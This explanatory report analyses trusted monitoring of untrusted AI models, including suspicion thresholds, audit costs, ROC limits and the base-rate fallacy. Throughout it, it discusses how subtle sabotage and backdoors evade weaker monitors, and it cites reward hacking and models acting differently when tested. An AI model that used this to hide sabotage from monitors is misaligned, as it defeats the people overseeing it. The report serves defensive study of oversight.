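# Attack subtlety and the cost of trusted monitoring for AI systems

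## What is trusted monitoring, and what does it cost?

Trusted monitoring is a way of getting useful work out of a capable AI model that its developer does not fully trust, called the untrusted model. A second, usually weaker model, called the trusted monitor, reads each piece of work and gives it a suspicion score. The score is higher the more the work looks like sabotage, meaning deliberately harmful work that passes for honest work. People then check the pieces with the highest scores and let the rest through. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes research on this problem as assuming a strong but untrustworthy model, a weak trusted one, and limited access to trusted human labour.

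Developers need monitors because they have too few careful human reviewers to read everything an AI system produces.

### Why use a model that nobody fully trusts?

Developers use a model they don't trust mostly because it is good at the work and there is a lot of work to do. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) Even if a person could check a day of agent work in a third of a day, checking all of it would take up every human working hour.

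A model counts as untrusted if its developer can't rule out that it is plotting something, even with no evidence that it is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some of the reasons. Developers can't put a model into every situation it might meet, so they rely on tests that stand in for real use. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a rare failure may take a long time to show up. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested behaved better in real use, respecting warnings more often than in comparable tests. That is good news about those models, but it also means the tests gave an inaccurate picture of their ordinary behaviour.

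The monitor should be weaker because a less capable model is less able to plan sabotage and keep the plan hidden through months of testing, so the developer has better grounds for believing that it isn't plotting. A second copy of the strong model would understand the work better, but if the first copy is inclined to sabotage, the second presumably is too. Even without that inclination, a copy may grade the strong model's work too favorably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models can recognize their own writing when they grade it, and give it higher marks than other models' writing. Using a different model as the judge reduces that bias.

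The drawback of a weaker monitor is that it understands less of what it reads. Developers have not always accepted that trade-off. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct the controls of a generic AI company. The automated monitors in their reconstruction have the capabilities of a frontier model, one of the most advanced available. Such a monitor probably notices more than a weaker one, but there is less reason to trust it.

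### One piece of work, from request to audit

Suppose an engineer asks the untrusted model for a function that checks whether a password-reset link has expired. The model returns forty lines of code and a short explanation. The monitor receives the request, the code and the explanation, with an instruction to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the code is to be deliberately harmful. In this example, it gives the code a score of 62.

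A simple program compares the score of 62 with the threshold, above which the system flags work. If the threshold is 80, the code goes into the company's software without further review. If the threshold is 50, the code joins a queue for audit by a person. The auditor reads the code, may run it, and then approves it or sends it back. If the flaw looks deliberate, the auditor starts an investigation.

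The score of 62 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores this monitor gives to everything else. It is not a 62% chance of sabotage, and another monitor might give the same code a 15.

The developer chooses the threshold. A lower one catches more sabotage but sends more honest work to audit. The sensible choice depends partly on what happens after a flag. OpenAI's first layer of screening aims to catch as many possible risks as it can, even if that means some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. That layer can tolerate false alarms because more automated checks come after it. Where a flag goes straight to a person, each false alarm takes up that person's time. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pipeline of automated flagging, then filtering and summarising, then a "bounded human audit" in which a small team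 reads a minority of cases in depth.

### A week of 10,000 submissions

Suppose a company's untrusted model makes 10,000 code submissions a week, and ten of them contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the code misbehave under chosen conditions. A single monitor scores every submission. The company's staff can audit 100 submissions a week (their audit budget), so the company sets one threshold that only the 100 highest scores exceed.

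Two of the example's assumptions are simplifications. Ten harmful submissions a week keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of how often real models sabotage their work. The example also assumes that an auditor who opens a harmful submission will recognise it, which is optimistic.

Without a monitor, the staff could pick 100 submissions at random. They would then find a backdoor about once every ten weeks. With a monitor, one week might look like this:

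| | Harmful | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and audited | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Passed | 6 | 9,894 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any monitoring. Here it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, which here is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Statisticians call it recall, or the true positive rate.

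The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of honest items that the monitor flags. Here it is 96 out of 9,990, or just under 1%.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 4 out of 100, or 4%.

A monitor can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision. In this example, it wrongly flags 96 honest submissions, which are fewer than 1% of all honest submissions but 96 of the 100 flags. Honest work is so much more common than sabotage that even a small fraction of it outnumbers the few harmful submissions. Precision therefore depends on how rare sabotage is, and a developer can't work it out from the quality of the monitor alone.

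A precision of 4% is low, but it is forty times the base rate. Auditors therefore find forty times as much sabotage per hour in flagged submissions as in random ones, although six backdoors still went through.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging this monitor. It sorted 9,898 of the 10,000 submissions correctly, or about 99%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 99.9%. A catch rate alone can be just as misleading. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported on a study in which AI models reading agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), but raised so many false alarms that human reviewers could not have kept up at scale.

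### What the checking costs

A developer pays for monitoring in audit hours, in computing, in delay, and in honest work that it blocks or has to redo.

If one audit takes half an hour, the hundred audits in the example take fifty hours, more than a full working week for one person, and forty-eight of those hours go to honest code. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) treats the capacity to oversee AI as a scarce resource for similar reasons. The scarcity gets worse as the use of agents grows, because the same reviewers have more submissions to check. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a company under this pressure will tend to loosen its controls gradually, for instance by dropping monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They inferred this from published descriptions of how companies work rather than observing it. The worry is still plausible, because a rule against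 something very rare will usually go a long time without catching anything.

The monitor has to score all 10,000 submissions, including the 9,900 that no person will open, so raising the threshold saves auditors' time but barely reduces the computing needed for scoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use, with wide variation between workloads. That figure covers a layered system in which detectors that use little computing pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more.

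Close reading costs far more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR used AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covered other evidence, including some 1.2 million file fragments. An investigation after a serious incident must be more thorough than weekly screening, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical price.

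Monitoring can delay either the work or the warning. If the company holds every submission until the monitor has scored it, honest work waits, and flagged honest work waits longer, until an auditor is free. If the company lets work go ahead and scores it afterwards, honest work doesn't wait, but a warning may come too late. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing agents' sessions after they end, so a score can arrive after a colleague has accepted the code. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in that time.

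False alarms also interrupt harmless work. OpenAI expects the teams that receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alert is a false positive. A harmless task that looks strange may therefore be paused if the team can't clear it in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that runs for hours or days on a single problem. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and resumes the session if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Pauses can also last much longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had restarted most of its paused training but was keeping some high-risk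 training environments on hold until people could review them by hand.

Redoing work is the less visible part of this cost. An auditor who can't decide whether an odd piece of code is safe may throw it away and ask a colleague to rewrite it. If the original code was safe, the company has paid for the same function twice.

### Blatant, sneaky and near-indistinguishable attacks

How much protection a developer gets for these costs depends on how well the sabotage blends in. Similarly, a builder who secretly wants a house to fail is harder to catch when the flaws look like ordinary work.

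A blatant attack would be like knocking out a wall that holds up the floor above. Anyone who walks in and knows what the wall was for will see that something is wrong.

A sneaky attack would be to run thinner electrical cable than the plans call for and plaster over it, so that the room looks normal. An inspector who opens the wall and compares the cable with the plans will find the fault, and may well suspect it was deliberate.

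In a near-indistinguishable attack, the builder lays one roof tile slightly wrong, where rain will get in. Careful roofers sometimes make the same mistake. An inspector could find the tile and still be unable to tell whether the mistake was deliberate, because the builder's intention hardly shows in the roof.

Research on coding and agent tasks has also found that subtler sabotage is generally harder to tell from honest work. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) therefore describes trusted monitoring as only partly effective against subtle backdoors.

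How subtle an attack is also depends on the inspector's tools and skill. The thin cable is hard to spot with a torch but obvious to an inspector with a meter that measures current through the wall. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a game between players of unequal strength, rated on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 91% of the points available in their games. At that gap, the estimated success rate for a scheme in which trusted models oversee stronger ones was 10% in a game about backdoors in code and 51.7% in a debating game. These estimates come from a theoretical model applied to games, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real company. As one would expect, success fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

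How well a monitor works also depends on what it can see. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* points out that a company may have a capable monitor but lack the logs to use it well. When OpenAI tested how easy its model GPT-6 Astra is to monitor, it measured separate catch rates for monitors that saw the model's written reasoning, its actions, or both, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Separate rates would be of little use if misconduct were equally visible to all three monitors.

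An attack's subtlety also depends on the honest work around it, because a flaw is easier to spot among careful work than among sloppy work. The honest work also changes over time. A new model may write in a different style from the old one, so that a monitor tuned to the old model misjudges what is normal. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem and a slower one, in which code written by agents gradually fills the company's software and becomes the standard that people and monitors use to judge new submissions.

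The running example therefore keeps the monitor and the honest work the same and varies only the attack. For blatant attacks, the average suspicion score of harmful work is 4 standard deviations above the average for honest work (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). For sneaky attacks the gap is 2 standard deviations, and for near-indistinguishable ones it is 0.5. In the week shown in the table, the monitor flagged four of the ten backdoors, which is roughly what a company could expect if all ten were sneaky.

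## How does subtlety change the suspicion scores?

The more an attack resembles honest work, the closer its suspicion scores are to those of honest submissions, and the more often an honest submission scores higher than a harmful one. A simple statistical model shows how much the two sets of scores overlap for blatant, sneaky and near-indistinguishable attacks.

### Two curves and a gap

In the model, the scores of honest submissions follow a bell-shaped normal curve, with most near the average and a few much higher or lower. For convenience, we call the honest average 0 and measure every score in standard deviations from it. Suppose the company's monitor gives honest code 20 points out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The password-reset function that got 62 points then has a score of 2.8.

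Suspicion scores for attacks follow a second normal curve of the same width, whose average is the separation, d. This is 4 for blatant attacks, 2 for sneaky ones and 0.5 for near-indistinguishable ones.

Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. For a threshold t, the two rates are:

- false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − d)

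Only the catch rate depends on d. If attacks become subtler while the threshold stays fixed, the monitor still flags the same share of honest work but catches less sabotage. Since nearly all flags are honest work, a developer who tracked only the number of flags would hardly notice the change.

If the monitor flags everything that scores above 2.33, it flags 1% of honest work. Blatant attacks score far above that threshold on average and sneaky ones a little below it, so the monitor catches 95% of blatant attacks and 37% of sneaky ones. It catches 3% of near-indistinguishable attacks.

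Privacy researchers use the same pair of normal curves to measure differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that outsiders can't tell whether a given person's record was in the data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) measures the protection by the gap between the two curves an outsider would have to tell apart. It describes a gap of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. By that standard, near-indistinguishable sabotage is about as well hidden as a record in a reasonably protected dataset.

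### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives one false alarm rate and one catch rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis. A monitor that assigned scores at random would produce a diagonal line, because it would catch sabotage at the same rate as it flagged honest work. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left, where false alarms are rare.

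In the two-curve model, the catch rate at a false alarm rate f is Φ(d − z), where z is the threshold that leaves a share f of honest work above it. Some points on the three curves are:

| Attack | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 10% | Caught at 50% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant (d = 4) | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Sneaky (d = 2) | 37% | 76% | 98% | 0.92 |
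| Near-indistinguishable (d = 0.5) | 3% | 22% | 69% | 0.64 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the model, the harmful item's score minus the honest item's score is normally distributed with mean d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and the probability that it is positive is Φ(d/√2). For near-indistinguishable attacks, the monitor ranks such a pair correctly 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

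To plot the curve for a real monitor, a developer needs items already known to be harmful or honest, which are hard to find. METR had begun using AI monitors to look for misbehaviour in its own tests but had no labelled examples to check them against. So it built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of manually reviewed agent transcripts that includes many runs confirmed as benign.

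### The best possible score

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, showed which rule has the highest catch rate for the same evidence and false alarm rate. Their result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the work is harmful divided by its probability if the work is honest. The best rule flags everything whose ratio is above a cutoff, and the permitted false alarm rate determines the cutoff.

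Flagging a certain kind of submission catches the share of harmful work that looks like that, but it also flags the share of honest work that does. The likelihood ratio is the harmful share divided by the honest share. If only a fixed share of honest work can be flagged, a monitor catches the most harmful work by flagging the kinds of submission with the highest ratios first and stopping when it reaches that limit. Any other rule that flags the same share of honest work must leave out something above the cutoff and include something below it, so it catches less.

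For the two normal curves, the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(dx − d²/2). This ratio always increases with x, so flagging the highest scores is the best rule. But the same score is much weaker evidence of a subtle attack. A sneaky attack is about 55 times as likely as honest work to produce a score of 3, while a near-indistinguishable attack is only about 4 times as likely.

The ratio rises with x for every positive d, so the developer doesn't need to know how subtle the attacks are to order the audit queue correctly. Not every model has this property. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule against one alternative is often not the best against another. Real sabotage comes in many kinds, and a monitor that is excellent at spotting weakened password checks may be mediocre at spotting leaked data. In that case, a single ranking has to trade off catching one kind of sabotage against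 catching another.

### A limit for every monitor

However a monitor works, it ends up dividing all possible submissions into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set A. The catch rate is the share of harmful work that falls in A, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest work that does. Mathematicians define the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference in these shares that any set can produce. It follows at once that

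catch rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomized monitor just picks among several flagged sets, and the average of their differences can't exceed the largest difference.

For the two normal curves, the best set for this purpose contains every score at which the harmful curve is higher than the honest one. Because the curves have equal width, they cross halfway between their averages, at d/2. A threshold there gives a catch rate of Φ(d/2) and a false alarm rate of 1 − Φ(d/2), so the difference is 2Φ(d/2) − 1. That is about 0.95 for blatant attacks, 0.68 for sneaky ones and 0.20 for near-indistinguishable ones. In the last case, the monitor catches 60% of the sabotage but also flags 40% of the honest work, which is more than any company could afford to audit.

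Dong and colleagues state the same limit in terms of errors. The false alarm rate plus the share of missed attacks is at least 1 minus the total variation distance. They call this a rough constraint, and it is very rough when false alarms are rare. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would allow a monitor to catch up to 21% of near-indistinguishable attacks, but the ROC curve gives 3%. The limit can rule out impossible claims about a monitor, but it is much less useful for predicting how well one will perform.

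Total variation distance (TV) also limits the area under the ROC curve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the upper limit as ½ + TV − TV²/2. For the two normal curves, this is slightly higher than the true area. For near-indistinguishable attacks, the limit is 0.68 and the true area is 0.64.

The figures above come from the scores, so they limit any rule that uses only those scores. A different monitor could read the same submissions and produce scores that lie further apart. Its limit is the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and honest submissions, as that monitor sees them. Dong and colleagues prove that processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. A monitor processes a submission into a number, so at best its score preserves all the evidence of sabotage in the submission.

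### Missed evidence and missing evidence

A small d can therefore occur because the monitor missed evidence it was shown or because it was not shown the evidence. A better monitor helps only in the first case.

Suppose the password-reset function assumes the time on each link is in one time zone, but the rest of the company's software writes it in another, so expired links keep working for several hours. A monitor that can read both pieces of code has enough information to detect the mismatch. A weak monitor may still miss it and give the function an ordinary suspicion score, while a stronger one would probably catch it.

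Even a stronger model can't tell whether the function is a backdoor if it sees only the function, because the same forty lines would be correct in a company that stores its times one way and a backdoor in a company that stores them another way. The company also has to show the monitor the code that writes the time.

Evidence can also be weak because honest work has the same flaw. If every harmful submission contained a certain visible mistake, and 30% of honest submissions did too, a perfect reader who had only that mistake to go on could reach a difference of 70 percentage points. To bring the limit down to 0.20, four in five honest submissions would need to contain the mistake. Few companies have code that bad. Near-indistinguishable attacks on a really skilled monitor therefore probably depend more on missing context than on imitating common mistakes. (An audit that turns up an honest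 bug counts as a false alarm in this model, although the company will be glad to have found it.)

Inconsistent scoring also lowers d. Suppose the evidence supports a d of 2, but the monitor adds random error with standard deviation s. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to √(1 + s²), and d falls to 2/√(1 + s²), which is 1.4 when s is 1 and 0.5 when s is about 3.9. At that level of error, an attack that is sneaky for a consistent monitor would be near-indistinguishable. Removing the error restores d to 2 but can't raise it further.

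*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar upper limit for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The accuracy of a perfect monitor that reads the reasoning exceeds that of a perfect monitor that sees only the request by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the reasoning reveals about the misconduct beyond what the request reveals. If I is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't make even a perfect monitor more accurate.

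Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall of real monitors to two kinds of error, both of which involve missing evidence. In an "information gap", the monitor misjudges what the reasoning implies about the model's output. In an "elicitation error", it would fail to recognise the misconduct even if it knew the output. They expect the second to matter more with current models, and suggest more capable monitors or more computing per judgment as remedies. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because it can predict its own output as well as anything can, but this helps little if the company doesn't trust the model.

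*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) uses a classifier's success at separating two samples to prove that the underlying distributions differ by at least a certain amount. Similarly, a monitor's success at separating harmful from honest work shows that the material contains evidence to tell them apart, but its failure doesn't show that such evidence is absent, because a better monitor might succeed with the same material.

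Some experiments suggest which cause is at work. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors usually did better with a filtered record than with the full one. A perfect monitor would do at least as well with the full record, because it could ignore the irrelevant parts. These monitors must therefore have missed evidence that they were shown.

In other experiments, monitors did better when they saw more than the model's actions and outputs. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried to catch reward hacking by an AI coding agent, and found that reading the agent's reasoning could be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. Their monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the o3-mini model it watched. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found much lower detection from actions alone, in two small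 models. Neither result is about deliberate sabotage, and a saboteur might reveal less in its written reasoning than a reward-hacking model does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also points out that extra material helps only if the monitor can use it.

### Where real scores depart from the model

Real scores won't follow two tidy normal curves of equal width. Some departures hardly matter, and others change the catch rate a great deal.

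Harmful scores could easily have a different spread from honest ones. A mixture of crude and careful sabotage would produce widely scattered scores, while sabotage that copied the usual style might produce tightly clustered ones. Neyman and Pearson worked through the case of unequal spreads, where a single cutoff on the score is no longer the best rule. If harmful scores are more scattered than honest ones, the best rule flags unusually low scores as well as high ones. If they are more tightly clustered, it flags a band of scores and passes everything above or below that band.

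*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) proves an extreme version, in which both curves have the same average and the second is narrower. The best rule then flags scores near the middle. If both averages were 0 and the harmful scores had half the spread of the honest ones, d would be 0 and the area under the ROC curve would be 0.5, the same as for random guessing. The total variation distance would still be about 0.32, because the harmful scores would cluster more tightly around the average. This would be of little use to a company, since even the best rule with a 1% false alarm rate would catch only 2% of the sabotage.

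A small share of unusual but honest code does more damage. Most honest code is routine, but some of it deletes files, handles encryption keys or switches off a warning for a good reason. Suppose 2% of honest submissions are of this kind and their scores average 3, while sneaky attacks still average 2. The area under the curve falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. But to keep false alarms at 1%, the company has to raise the threshold from 2.3 to 3.1, and the catch rate for sneaky attacks drops from 37% to 13%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls this an operating-point failure, in which the detector ranks harmful items well overall but scores them below the threshold needed to control false alarms.

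Coarse scores cause a milder loss. A monitor may use only a few round numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, so that many submissions tie. In the two-curve model, suppose the monitor rounds every score down to a whole number of standard deviations. The company can then flag scores of 2 or more, with 2.3% false alarms, or scores of 3 or more, with 0.1%. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) shows that this kind of rounding keeps some points of the original trade-off, and that reaching the rates between them requires choosing at random among tied items. To get exactly 1% false alarms, the company would flag every submission scoring 3 or more and a random 40% or so of those tied at 2. It would catch about 30% of sneaky attacks, compared with 37% before rounding.

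Some of that loss is avoidable. When a language model gives a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number and normally reports only one of them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats the reported number as a rounded version of a hidden continuous judgment. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the probability-weighted average of the possible scores instead. Two submissions that would both get a 7 might then get 6.8 and 7.3. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores of this kind usually beat single whole numbers, although no one score range was reliably best. These papers tested models that judge the quality of answers, so it is unclear how much the approach would help with detecting sabotage.

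### Equal areas, unequal catch rates

The area under the ROC curve is the figure that researchers most often report for a monitor, and it can hide the differences that matter most to a company with few auditors. Take three monitors whose honest scores all have average 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose area is 0.92 in each case. They differ only in their harmful scores:

| Harmful scores | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 10% | Caught at 30% |
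|---|---|---|---|
| Average 2, same spread as honest | 37% | 76% | 93% |
| Average 3.2, twice the spread | 66% | 83% | 91% |
| Average 1.6, half the spread | 7% | 73% | 98% |

The monitor with widely spread harmful scores catches almost ten times as much as the one with tightly clustered scores at a 1% false alarm rate, but less at 30%. The area under the ROC curve averages over all false alarm rates, including those at which the company would audit a third or more of its honest code. Even if the company flagged the best band of scores for the third monitor, as Neyman and Pearson's rule recommends, it would catch only slightly more than 10% at a 1% false alarm rate.

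Measured detectors with nearly the same area under the ROC curve can also catch different shares of deception at a low false alarm rate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the same pool of deceptive and honest text. Two of them had areas of 0.679 and 0.685, but at a 1% false alarm rate, one caught 1.8% of the deception and the other caught 5.5%. If the scores for honest and deceptive text followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an area of 0.68 would catch about 5%.

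A high area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee a high catch rate at low false alarm rates either. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an area of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. If honest and falsified work had scores that followed normal curves of equal width, that area would give a catch rate of about 79% at 2% false alarms and 71% at 1%. The probe caught 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is imperfect because *AgentDecept* counted false alarms per turn and catches per trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps on one task. Still, the catch rate fell by two-thirds between 2% and 1% false alarms, which suggests that a few honest turns had very high scores.

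A detector with a larger area under the curve can even catch less at the same false alarm limit. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a detector with an area of 0.957 on one dataset caught 64% at a 5% false alarm limit, while a detector with an area of 0.935 on another dataset caught 72%. The datasets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two detectors, but it does show that a developer would have learned little from the area alone.

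*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) explains how good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy among the highest scores. One simple method for guessing whether an example was in a model's training data was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, while the 1% it rated least likely were all correctly identified as not training data. A monitor with that pattern would be nearly worthless to auditors who review only the highest-scoring cases. *ImpMIA* (2025) later compared two methods for the same task, both with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.81, and found that one of them failed at very low false alarm rates.

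Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the catch rate at a fixed low false alarm rate, along with the full ROC curve on a scale that enlarges its left-hand end. Medical statisticians give similar advice. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes two heart measurements with the same area under the curve, 0.74, one of which may be better at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones. It advises against ranking tests by total area when their curves cross, and suggests measuring the area only over false alarm rates a user could accept. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* does this with a limit of 10%, which would still be far too high for the company in the running example.

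However, the left-hand end rests on very little data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives no catch rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 honest items, because a single false alarm would exceed 1%. With exactly 100 honest items, the measured catch rate depends on the one or two with the highest suspicion scores.

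## Where must the threshold sit, and how many false alarms follow?

A company can set the threshold by deciding how much sabotage it wants to catch, then working out how much honest code its staff will have to read. It can also start with how much its staff can read and work out how much sabotage they will catch. The choice hardly matters against blatant attacks, but the two methods give very different thresholds against subtler ones.

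### Catching nine backdoors in ten

Take the week of 10,000 submissions, ten of which contain a backdoor, and suppose the company wants to catch nine of the ten. The catch rate is 1 − Φ(t − d), and 90% of a normal curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its average. The threshold t must therefore be d − 1.28, which gives:

- false alarm rate f = 1 − Φ(d − 1.28)
- honest submissions flagged = 9,990 × f
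- precision = 9 / (9 + 9,990 × f)

| Attack | Threshold | False alarm rate | Honest submissions flagged | Precision | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant (d = 4) | 2.72 | 0.33% | 33 | 21% | 14 |
| Sneaky (d = 2) | 0.72 | 24% | 2,360 | 0.4% | 790 |
| Near-indistinguishable (d = 0.5) | −0.78 | 78% | 7,820 | 0.1% | 2,610 |

The hours are based on 20 minutes per flagged item rather than the half hour assumed earlier (the section on lowering the cost gives the source of the 20-minute figure). With a 40-hour week, monitoring for blatant attacks takes about a third of one auditor's time, while monitoring for sneaky attacks takes 20 auditors and for near-indistinguishable ones 65.

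The negative threshold in the last row means the company has to audit even submissions that look more innocent than the average honest one. Staff who picked submissions at random would have to read 9,000 to find nine backdoors on average, and using the monitor reduces that only to about 7,830.

### Holding false alarms at 1%

Most companies have to start from the reading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines the false alarm rate a monitor can run at. At a 1% false alarm rate, the staff read about 100 honest submissions a week. The workload stays between 33 and 37 hours, but those hours find far less when the sabotage is subtle:

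| Attack | Catch rate | Backdoors caught a week | Precision | Staff hours per backdoor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 9.5 | 9% | 4 |
| Sneaky | 37% | 3.7 | 4% | 9 |
| Near-indistinguishable | 3% | 0.3 | 0.3% | 99 |

Random reading would take 333 hours per backdoor, so reading the highest-scored outputs finds backdoors faster, even when attacks are nearly indistinguishable. The search quickly becomes slower, though, from nine hours for each of the first few backdoors to about 143 extra hours for each additional one when raising the catch rate for sneaky attacks from 37% to 90%.

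A company with 100 audits a week can catch 90% of attacks only if d is at least 3.6. Attacks with a d of 3.6 are nearly as obvious as the blatant attacks in the example.

### The base-rate fallacy

People often judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition it tests for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most flagged submissions in the running example are honest for the same reason.

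Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and has up to two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which at most two are hostile. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

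| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

In the last row, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day. Catching 30% fewer attacks barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but a hundredfold rise in false alarms lowers it drastically. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000 events. He found that several detectors with published results missed that standard by a factor of ten to a thousand, although a few came close. He suspected that one large evaluation had made detectors look better than they were, because its harmless traffic hardly varied between training and testing.

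His reasoning also applies to trusted monitoring because it uses only Bayes' theorem. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the odds before monitoring multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate. In the running example, the odds before monitoring are 1 to 999.

His target of 1 in 100,000 is stricter than the running example requires, because the example's base rate is fifty times as high. A company that wants to catch 90% of backdoors and have half its flags be real needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,100. That is still demanding, since it requires a d of 4.4. If half its flags must be real, the company could catch 80% of backdoors when attacks are blatant (d = 4), but only 1.5% when they are sneaky.

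Axelsson's table also varies the two rates separately, although he points out elsewhere that they are linked. When an attack's subtlety is fixed, a company can't lower its false alarm rate without also catching fewer attacks. Axelsson's requirement of 70% caught at 1 false alarm in 100,000 corresponds to a d of 4.8, so a detector could meet it only if intrusions were more obvious than the ones this report calls blatant.

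His assumption about the officer is the least certain to apply to AI monitoring. He expected people to lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, based on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security. An officer with other work to do can ignore an alarm, but an auditor whose job is to read 100 submissions a week will at least open them. A precision of 4% may therefore be tolerable in a review queue even if it would make an alarm useless.

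Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because computers' log data would grow faster than the number of intrusions. The same could happen with AI agents. If they write twice as much code with the same ten backdoors, the base rate halves, and precision at a fixed threshold roughly halves too.

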